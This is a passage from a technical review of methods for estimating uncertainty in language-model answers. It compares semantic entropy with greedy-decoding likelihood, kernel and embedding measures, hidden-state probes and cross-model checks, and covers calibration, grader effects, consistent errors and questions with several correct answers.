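A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs about the same person can include different ones. Farquhar and colleagues first considered resampling each sentence given the text before it. But one new sentence might be about the person's family and another about their profession, even if the model is sure of both. The choice of topic inflates the entropy much as the choice of words does.

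They solved this by turning each claim back into a question. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure then had four steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer. For a claim about a birthplace, one might be "Where was this person born?"
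3. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

The researchers checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. The entropy score separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the system kept more than 80% of them. When the system kept 80% or less, P(True) did slightly better.

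Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because some of the questions didn't address the main point of the claim. The experiment is also small, and it doesn't compare uncertainty about meaning with variation in wording. The researchers couldn't compute string entropy because GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time. The experiment shows that disagreement between short answers can reveal false claims in a longer text, but the method requires 18 extra answers per claim.

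### Later comparisons

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison on the same five datasets with four older models of about 7 billion parameters. Its prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", which leaves less variation in wording for semantic entropy to remove. For the plain LLaMA 2 model, semantic entropy beat string entropy on all five datasets, but only by 0.025 to 0.037. For Falcon, semantic entropy was far ahead on BioASQ (0.831 to 0.655), level on SQuAD (0.665 each) and behind on the arithmetic problems (0.698 to 0.732).

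Each of these AUROCs has an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the individual comparisons are inconclusive. Together they suggest a real but modest advantage on short answers, smaller than the 0.10 that Farquhar and colleagues found on sentence-length answers. The paper's own method, which groups answers differently, came first or joint first in 15 of 20 settings, but the researchers had tuned it separately for each model and dataset to maximize AUROC.

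*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models. The researchers gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five replies to each. The prompts were word problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The researchers compared semantic entropy with the entropy of the final answers and found no measurable difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, both had an AUROC of 0.799.

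The setup explains this result. A program had already removed any variation in wording by reducing each reply to a number, an option letter or a verdict on whether it followed the instruction, and both measures then grouped these by exact match. The experiment didn't test free-form sentences, but it suggests that a system doesn't need an entailment model if it can extract the final answer reliably.

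Strong models make few mistakes on easy questions, which makes it hard to measure how well an uncertainty score predicts them. GPT-4o made so few that the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.514 to 0.768, or from almost useless to fairly good.

### The likelihood of a single answer

The most serious challenge to semantic entropy comes from a score that needs no extra samples. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose using the probability of the likeliest answer string. Finding that string exactly would require searching an enormous number of sequences, so they approximate it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The score, called G-NLL, is

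G-NLL = −(log P(s₁ | x) + log P(s₂ | s₁, x) + …)

where each sᵢ is the most probable next token. A high value means low confidence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists it next to perplexity, which is based on the average of the same logarithms instead of their sum.

The theoretical argument is that the measure of uncertainty depends on how predictions are scored. Entropy follows from scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A simpler rule scores a forecast only on whether its top-ranked outcome occurred. Under that rule, the model's uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of its most likely string, regardless of how the remaining probability is distributed.

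This score has the flaw described earlier, that several phrasings can split the probability of one answer, but it is much easier to measure than entropy. Aichberger and colleagues simulated distributions small enough to compute the true values, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true probability of the most likely string, whereas estimates of string entropy varied a lot even with several samples. A flawed score that can be measured precisely may rank answers better than a sounder one estimated from ten samples.

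They then tested six models, four from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Falcon Mamba, on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP. Averaged over everything, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721, discrete semantic entropy 0.707, probability-based semantic entropy 0.690 and string entropy 0.677. G-NLL was best in 13 of 18 settings, though its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in only five of them. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

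| Answers | Grader | String entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| The same short phrases | Language model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Full sentences | Language model | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

For full sentences, where wording varies most, G-NLL was best for three of the models and discrete semantic entropy for the other three. With the largest instruction-trained model, G-NLL scored 0.562, compared with 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. Discrete semantic entropy also beat string entropy in every row, so the experiment doesn't show that variation in wording is harmless. But it does show that G-NLL provides much of the benefit from a single answer, with about a tenth of the computation for generating answers, if token probabilities are available.

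The low AUROCs for sentence-length answers are harder to explain. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on such answers across five datasets, including these three. The two experiments used different models and graders, and neither isolates the cause. An operator can't assume that semantic entropy will reach an AUROC of 0.79 on a newer model.

### How much depends on the grader

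The first two rows of the table describe the same short answers. Grading them with a language model instead of word overlap lowered every score's AUROC by about 0.1, which is several times the difference between G-NLL and semantic entropy.

Random grading errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and an uncertainty score has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the grader misgrades a random 10% of the answers, the measured AUROC falls to 0.74. Such errors make figures from different papers hard to compare, but on average they don't change how the uncertainty scores rank.

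Systematic errors in marking answers can change how the uncertainty scores rank. The word-overlap rule here marked an answer correct only if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "capital city is Paris", the F1 score is 0.4 and the correct answer is marked wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower total probability, which raises its G-NLL uncertainty score, so G-NLL appears to have predicted an error. This may partly explain why G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy was about 0.02 when answers were marked by word overlap and 0.01 when they were marked by the language model.

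A language model isn't a perfect grader either. Farquhar and colleagues checked several automatic graders against human judgments and chose GPT-4 because it matched them best. Even with a perfect grader, the design would work only for questions that have a reference answer, and it would count consistent errors along with confabulations.

### Are probabilities over meanings calibrated?

Kuhn and colleagues used AUROC partly because they thought calibration was impossible to test for free-form answers. Testing it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible way to phrase the correct answer. Later researchers avoided this problem by estimating the probabilities of meanings from samples.

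In their review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy against other measures by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. They compared it with the likelihood of a single answer for Llama and Mistral, and with the confidence the model stated in words for GPT-5.2.

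| Model and questions | Calibration error: comparison score | Calibration error: semantic entropy | AUROC: comparison score | AUROC: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.197 | 0.028 | 0.514 | 0.577 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 0.328 | 0.023 | 0.633 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | 0.342 | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.045 | 0.213 | 0.505 | 0.542 |
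| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.621 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | 0.201 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.624 |

On Natural Questions, calibration improved greatly for the two small models, but that doesn't make the score a useful filter. For Mistral, semantic entropy was almost perfectly calibrated but ranked answers barely better than guessing. On TriviaQA, calibration got worse for two of the three models.

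The review's formula for turning entropy into confidence may account for some of the low AUROCs. The formula is 1 − H/log M, where H is the semantic entropy and M is the number of meanings in the samples. Confidence is therefore zero whether the samples contain two equally likely meanings or ten. This discards the number of meanings, which was a good predictor of errors on its own in the 2023 experiment. Some of the review's figures also conflict. For semantic entropy with Mistral on TriviaQA, it reports a calibration error of 0.025 and a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness) of 0.480. Under the usual definitions, the Brier score can't exceed about 0.33 with that calibration error.

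*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence, from more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments used TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence.

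Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in single words or full sentences. This held even for models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

The proposed explanation is that training would already have corrected any miscalibration that was easy to correct. Suppose a model gives its top meaning a probability of 70% on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, includes the term −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or 0.696. If the model lowered the probability of every phrasing of that meaning, to a total of 60%, this term would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.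 They assume, but don't prove, that ordinary training finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

An adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be spread over meanings. To test this, researchers trained small add-ons to predict that spread from the question alone, using base models from the Qwen2.5 family on GSM8K. Models whose add-ons predicted the spread well also tended to be well calibrated.

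Training that rewards preferred answers can break this calibration, because it no longer minimizes the same loss. In one comparison, a Mistral base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version that then went through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Models after such training were mostly overconfident. Chatbots usually go through some training of this type, so agreement among 90% of a chatbot's samples doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. An operator would have to measure the actual accuracy on graded questions. Overconfidence doesn't necessarily damage the ranking, though, and not every model is overconfident. For o1-preview, as described earlier, the frequency of the top answer roughly matched its accuracy.

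Step-by-step reasoning caused the opposite problem, underconfidence, in base models. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples reached it. The explanation for good calibration doesn't apply here because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the rest make scattered mistakes, the confidence is only 60%. A filter that required 90% agreement would withhold the majority answer, even though it is almost certainly correct and the disagreement isn't caused by differences in wording.

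## Audits of the grouping step, and measures that do without it

Semantic entropy depends on how a program groups answers by meaning, and the program can wrongly split or merge them. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the program puts one in a separate cluster, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If it divides them five and five, the entropy is 0.69, as high as for a model that gives two conflicting answers equally often. Such splits make the filter again decline questions because the wording varies, even though the model has only one answer. Wrong merges hide doubt. If five answers are KRAS G12C, five are KRAS G12D and the program puts them all together, the entropy is 0 and the filter accepts an answer even though the model is evenly split between the two.

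### The BSkyB example

The earlier question about BSkyB's digital service shows how a split can arise. Of the three samples that Farquhar and colleagues print, one gives the date as 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. If these were the only samples, splitting them into two clusters would give a discrete entropy of 0.64, close to the two-cluster maximum of 0.69. String entropy led to the right judgement here because the sentences hardly varied.

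The entailment test worked as designed. A launch on 1 October 1998 entails a launch in 1998, but not the reverse, so the two-way rule separates the answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticizes the rule for treating equivalence as all or nothing, since a little additional correct information can put an answer in a new cluster.

A looser rule that grouped any two answers that don't contradict each other would prevent some splits but cause some wrong merges. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other. Under the greedy procedure, the result would depend on the order of the samples. If "1998" came first, both dates would join its cluster and the entropy would be 0. If "1 October 1998" came first, "3 March 1998" would start a new cluster.

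### How often the clusters match human judgment

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment method on two sets of answers and found that it correctly judged whether two answers meant the same thing 92.7% and 95.3% of the time. One question requires many such judgments, so the chance of at least one error is higher than the error rate for a single judgment. Suppose ten answers mean the same thing and the classifier wrongly separates 5% of such pairs, independently of one another. The procedure compares the other nine answers with the first, so the chance of at least one false split is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

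McCabe and colleagues ran a more demanding audit. They sampled 100 answers from GPT-4o mini to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then counted the pairs of answers on which each program agreed with that person about whether they belonged together:

| Method | Questions with several meanings among the answers | Questions with one meaning |
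|---|---|---|
| Language model as entailment judge | 84% | 80% |
| Smaller entailment classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Clusters of embeddings, five variants | 66–82% | 60–80% |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists.

The last column matters most for over-abstention. When all the answers meant the same, the language model wrongly separated 20% of the pairs and the classifier 11%, even without seeing the question. Splitting 100 such answers into groups of 89 and 11 would separate about 20% of the pairs and give an entropy of 0.35 instead of 0. The audit relied on one person and one set of questions, but it suggests that semantic entropy still contains some wording entropy.

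### Estimating how many meanings the samples missed

Missed meanings cause the opposite error, making the entropy too low. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, whose third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest would appear an average of 0.88 times in ten samples.

Their correction begins by estimating the "semantic alphabet size", the total number of meanings the model could give. If n samples contain k meanings, f of which appear only once, a standard estimate is

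k × n/(n − f)

If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or 3.3 meanings. If they fall into groups of three and two, plus five single answers, the estimate is 7 × 10/5, or 14. The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero.

McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate of the total number of meanings, which uses the classifier's entailment probabilities without forming clusters. For two answers with an average entailment probability of w, the estimate is 2/(1 + w), which is one if w is 1, 1.33 if w is 0.5 and two if w is 0. They use the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone if all the answers differ. They then divide the number of observed meanings by the chosen estimate to get the coverage used in the entropy correction.

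Correcting for missed meanings can worsen the error caused by false splits, because a correct answer wrongly placed in its own cluster looks like a rare meaning. Suppose the program wrongly splits ten equivalent answers into a cluster of nine and a cluster of one. The existing correction by Chao and Shen then raises the entropy estimate from 0.33 to 0.53, although the true value is 0. McCabe and colleagues take the clusters as given and acknowledge that false splits could make the final entropy estimate too high.

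They also ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they detected wrong sentence-length answers, across five models and four datasets. Their corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, ahead of every other version of semantic entropy. Their estimate of the number of meanings did at least as well, which fits the good performance of a simple count in the 2023 experiment. String entropy ranked third or fourth, while ordinary semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh, which conflicts with the result of Farquhar and colleagues. Models may vary their wording more when they are wrong, as mentioned earlier, or errors in the clusters may have cancelled out the benefit of clustering.

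### Kernel language entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing with degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as just as different as "apple" and "house". The kernel method is meant to give the first pair a lower uncertainty.

The version that did best works as follows:

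1. An entailment classifier labels each pair of answers in both directions. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, so a pair gets a total weight between 0 and 2.
2. A program puts the weights in a matrix W and computes L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each answer's total weight.
3. It computes the heat kernel, K = e^(−tL). The name comes from the equation for heat flow. Similarity spreads through the network of answers, so two answers become more similar if both resemble a third. The setting t controls how far it spreads.
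4. It divides each entry K(i, j) by √(K(i, i) × K(j, j)) and by the number of answers. The diagonal entries now add up to 1.
5. It finds the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of this matrix, which describe how much weight lies along each independent direction, and computes −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …). This is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics.

After step 4, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if s is 0, as for two separate meanings, and 0 if s is 1. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33.

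With ten answers and t = 0.3, a value that Nikitin and colleagues consider a reasonable default, the two measures compare as follows:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
| Five "1998", five "1 October 1998" | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Five each of two conflicting answers, labeled as a contradiction | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Five each of two conflicting answers, labeled neutral | 0.69 | 0.61 |

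The kernel scores the BSkyB answers as much closer to agreement than to conflict, which semantic entropy can't do. But the last row shows a weakness. If the classifier labels KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as neutral instead of contradictory, the kernel counts them as half similar, and more than half of the measured doubt disappears. Strict grouping puts them in separate groups under either label.

Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of them. For LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, it raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ. For Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, it was slightly worse, at 0.76 against 0.78.

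Later comparisons differ on how much the kernel helps. McCabe and colleagues, who asked for full sentences, ranked the kernel among the top three of their eleven scores. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and found that for all six models the heat kernel did no better on average than discrete semantic entropy. Answer length may explain the difference, since brief answers leave less room for partial agreement.

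### Pairwise similarity

Strict grouping also works less well on longer answers because they contain more details that can differ. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between average answer length and the number of clusters was 0.83. If all ten answers fall into separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, however close their meanings are.

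Their alternative needs no clusters. For n answers, with f(i, j) as the similarity of answers i and j, it computes

U = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

where τ is a scaling factor, usually 1. The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbors, which lowers the uncertainty. With ten answers and similarities between 0 and 1, U runs from −3.30 when all are identical to −2.46 when none have anything in common. The negative values don't matter, since a filter needs only the ranking.

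Averaged over five datasets, this score had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. For the other five models, the improvement was between 0.01 and 0.04.

The weakness is the choice of f. Nguyen and colleagues got these results with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure described earlier, so the score again depends on wording. ROUGE-L gives a similarity of 0.5 both to "1998" and "1 October 1998", which are compatible, and to "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which conflict. The grader also relied on word overlap, which may have made this score look better than it is, as it may have done for G-NLL. When McCabe and colleagues used a language model as the grader, this score ranked sixth, still above ordinary semantic entropy but below string entropy.

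### Embedding measures

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* proposes averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. An additional correct detail then lowers the similarity a little instead of creating a new cluster. But embeddings mostly capture topic, so conflicting answers to the same question can still have high similarity.

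Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combined embedding similarity with entailment scores and varied the weight of each. An equal mix did best on average, entailment alone did somewhat worse, and embeddings alone did worst.

Li and Du also let an answer belong partly to several groups, which on all four datasets worked better than assigning it to just one. They then replaced the usual entropy of the eigenvalues with −log(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which gives less weight to small eigenvalues, so a stray answer adds less uncertainty. For eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, the new formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.33, while for 0.5 and 0.5 both formulas give 0.69. Their method had the best or second-best AUROC in most comparisons, but they chose this formula after seeing how it performed on the same four datasets with one of the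 same models, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Raveendran and colleagues keep the clusters but form them from embeddings of each answer together with the question. A program tries different numbers of clusters, each built around one of the actual answers, and picks a number that makes the clusters compact and well separated. This takes one embedding per answer instead of up to 90 entailment calls, and an operator can look at the central answer of each cluster to see the main alternatives among the model's answers.

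But the search starts at two clusters. The program uses a single cluster only if the embeddings are practically identical, so ten different phrasings about refineries would still count as at least two meanings. This problem may have rarely appeared in the experiments, which used brief answers that are often repeated exactly. The gains were also small. For Falcon on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy. Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, the method needs graded answers for tuning.

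### Probes that predict semantic entropy

All these measures require several answers to every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers only to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state while the model gave its most likely answer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their discrete semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. The training needs no reference answers, because the labels depend only on how much the model's own answers disagree.

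The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state from just before the first word of the answer, so a system could decline to answer without first generating a response. Some of the highest values were misleading because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few meanings, and a probe can do well just by recognizing them.

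Another test makes it less likely that the probes rely only on such shortcuts. The researchers gave LLaMA 2 7B TriviaQA questions along with passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well semantic entropy probes and probes trained directly on whether answers were right detected wrong answers. The two were about equal on datasets used in training, but on other datasets the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. One explanation is that correctness depends on facts outside the network, while disagreement among the model's answers is a property of the model itself and so is easier to read from its hidden states.

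The probes still detected errors less well than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They also need access to hidden states, which many commercial services don't provide. Their training labels come from clusters, so a probe can learn the grouping program's mistakes, including its false splits.

### Whether "same meaning" depends on the asker

A better classifier can't settle every case, because the right grouping depends on what the answer is for. A student who wants to know which gene sotorasib targets can treat KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same answer, but a doctor choosing a treatment can't, because the drug targets only G12C. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say of a question about BSkyB that separating an answer that gives the year from one that gives the exact date would be right in some contexts, but probably not for that question.

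The formula for splitting entropy also applies to levels of detail. For dates,

H(day) = H(year) + H(day | year)

Suppose a model answers 1 October 1998 half the time and 3 March 1998 the other half. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are grouped by day and 0 if they are grouped by year. A filter that groups by day will decline to answer someone who only wants the year, even though every sample agrees on it, while one that groups by year will give someone who needs the exact date a guess between two days.

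This calculation works only if every answer names a day. A sample that says just "1998" may leave out the day because the model is unsure of it or because the sentence was short, and the text alone doesn't show which. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) avoids the issue by assuming that all correct answers to a question belong to one class. Under strict entailment, the BSkyB answers break that assumption. All three samples are correct, but the larger class contains only two of them, so a score based on its share would be 67%.

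Farquhar and colleagues' prompt for the entailment judge includes the question but not the asker's purpose, so it can be unclear how much detail matters when comparing answers. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by asking for a fixed level of detail, such as "In what year did BSkyB launch its digital service?", or by extracting only the year from each answer before comparing them. Both methods work for dates and names, but the right level of detail is harder to specify for a question such as what a protein does.

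## Stress tests: consistent errors and ambiguous questions

A filter based on semantic entropy relies on the assumption that a model knows the answer if its answers agree in meaning, and doesn't if they vary. Matta and colleagues point out that researchers who study sampled answers usually make this assumption without stating it. It can fail even when the program groups every answer correctly, because a model can repeat one wrong answer every time or give many different answers that are all correct.

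Matta and colleagues tested whether agreement among samples behaves like a coherent belief. They asked two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and also asked the second step alone, giving the director's name. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should never be lower. For a Qwen reasoning model with 16 samples per question, it was lower on 31% of questions. Sampling noise probably explains some of this, since two estimates from 16 samples often differ by chance.

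### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

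The researchers then tested how well several scores separate each type of error from right answers. The AUROCs below are ranges over four models and two datasets:

| Score | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
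| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low figures for semantic entropy are expected, since consistent errors have an entropy of zero and no correct answer can have less. An operator who still sees errors may lower the entropy threshold, which will withhold more correct answers without removing any consistent errors.

Some of these errors are common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions that people often get wrong, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on it. The average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060).

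Others arise because the model lacks some context but answers as if it had it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions containing words with a special local meaning. Without the definition, disagreement across ten samples from DeepSeek V4 Flash predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62. The AUROC fell to 0.56 for common words given a new meaning, presumably because the model kept applying the usual one.

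A model can even be confidently wrong about something it knows. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then added an irrelevant introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, which made some answers wrong. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10% to 40% of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong. These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer. The paper's semantic entropy results may be unreliable because it prints the 2023 formula that ranks uncertainty backwards, but token probabilities showed the same pattern.

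Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, a switch that leaves the weights unchanged. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives the wrong answers 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six pairs match, so the value is 0.5. Reasoning raised this value in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH-500. The value also rose in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so the increase doesn't only reflect reasoning solving the easier problems.

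### What token probabilities and other models add

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, note that token probabilities could in principle catch some errors when semantic entropy is zero. Ten samples can miss a rival answer even when the token probabilities show some doubt. But if the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%, the token probabilities show almost no doubt either.

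Results for token probability are mixed. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, it was at best a weak signal of consistent errors. Pishehvar and colleagues found that on synthetic arithmetic problems, it ranked errors worse than chance in four measurements. Althoubi found that for the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. Before using token probability, an operator would need to check on graded answers whether a high value predicts right or wrong answers.

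A second model provides more independent evidence. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, which is why adding a probe on a second model improved detection in their experiment.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper check that needs no training. One model answers, and a second model reads the answer and computes how probable each token is. For T tokens, the score is

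exp(−(1/T) × (log P₂(s₁ | x) + … + log P₂(s_T | x, s₁ … s_T₋₁)))

where P₂ is the second model's probability. In their example, Llama 3 8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. But when Qwen2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with supporting passages, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the same calculation using Llama's own probabilities. Like other scores computed from exact tokens, it can also rise when a correct answer is phrased unusually.

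In *CoE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead group answers from several models by meaning. They then add the models' average semantic entropy to a measure of how far the models differ from their combined distribution. Suppose one model always answers KRAS G12C and another always answers KRAS G12D. The entropy within each model is 0, and the disagreement between them is 0.69. If each model splits its answers evenly between the two, the entropy within each is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0.

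The total is 0.69 in both cases. With equal weights, it always equals the semantic entropy of the pooled answers, so an operator has to look at the two parts separately to find the source of the doubt. In a test on 200 TriviaQA questions with three models, the total had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for average semantic entropy. But using the total to reject the most uncertain questions left answers that were no more accurate than those left by using the average.

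Comparing a model's answer with a second model's can't reveal an error they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or if they are more accurate. Cross-checking may therefore become less useful as models improve.

### Different answers that are all right

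Suppose someone asks a model to name a city in France, and it answers Paris with probability 0.4, Lyon with 0.3, Marseille with 0.2 and Nice with 0.1. Every answer is right, but they have different meanings, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

The model gets the earlier question about sotorasib wrong half the time, but that question scores only 0.69. Any threshold low enough to block the sotorasib answer therefore also blocks a city that is certain to be right. Better grouping can't fix this, because Paris and Lyon are different answers.

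Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the process itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express this as a formula. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's distribution over meanings, then

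total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p*. It is the sum of p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)) over all answers y, and it is zero only if the two distributions match.

For sotorasib, p* puts all its weight on KRAS G12C, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. Suppose a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* answers Elsa half the time and Anna the other half, and p* also gives each name a probability of 0.5. The aleatoric part is then 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0. The model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for both questions, so any score computed from them alone must be the same for both. Tomov and colleagues prove that, in general, the answer distribution alone can't be used to distinguish ignorance from a question with several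 answers.

They also prove that when a question has only one right answer, high entropy does imply ignorance. That helps explain why semantic entropy does well on datasets such as TriviaQA, where most questions have one right answer.

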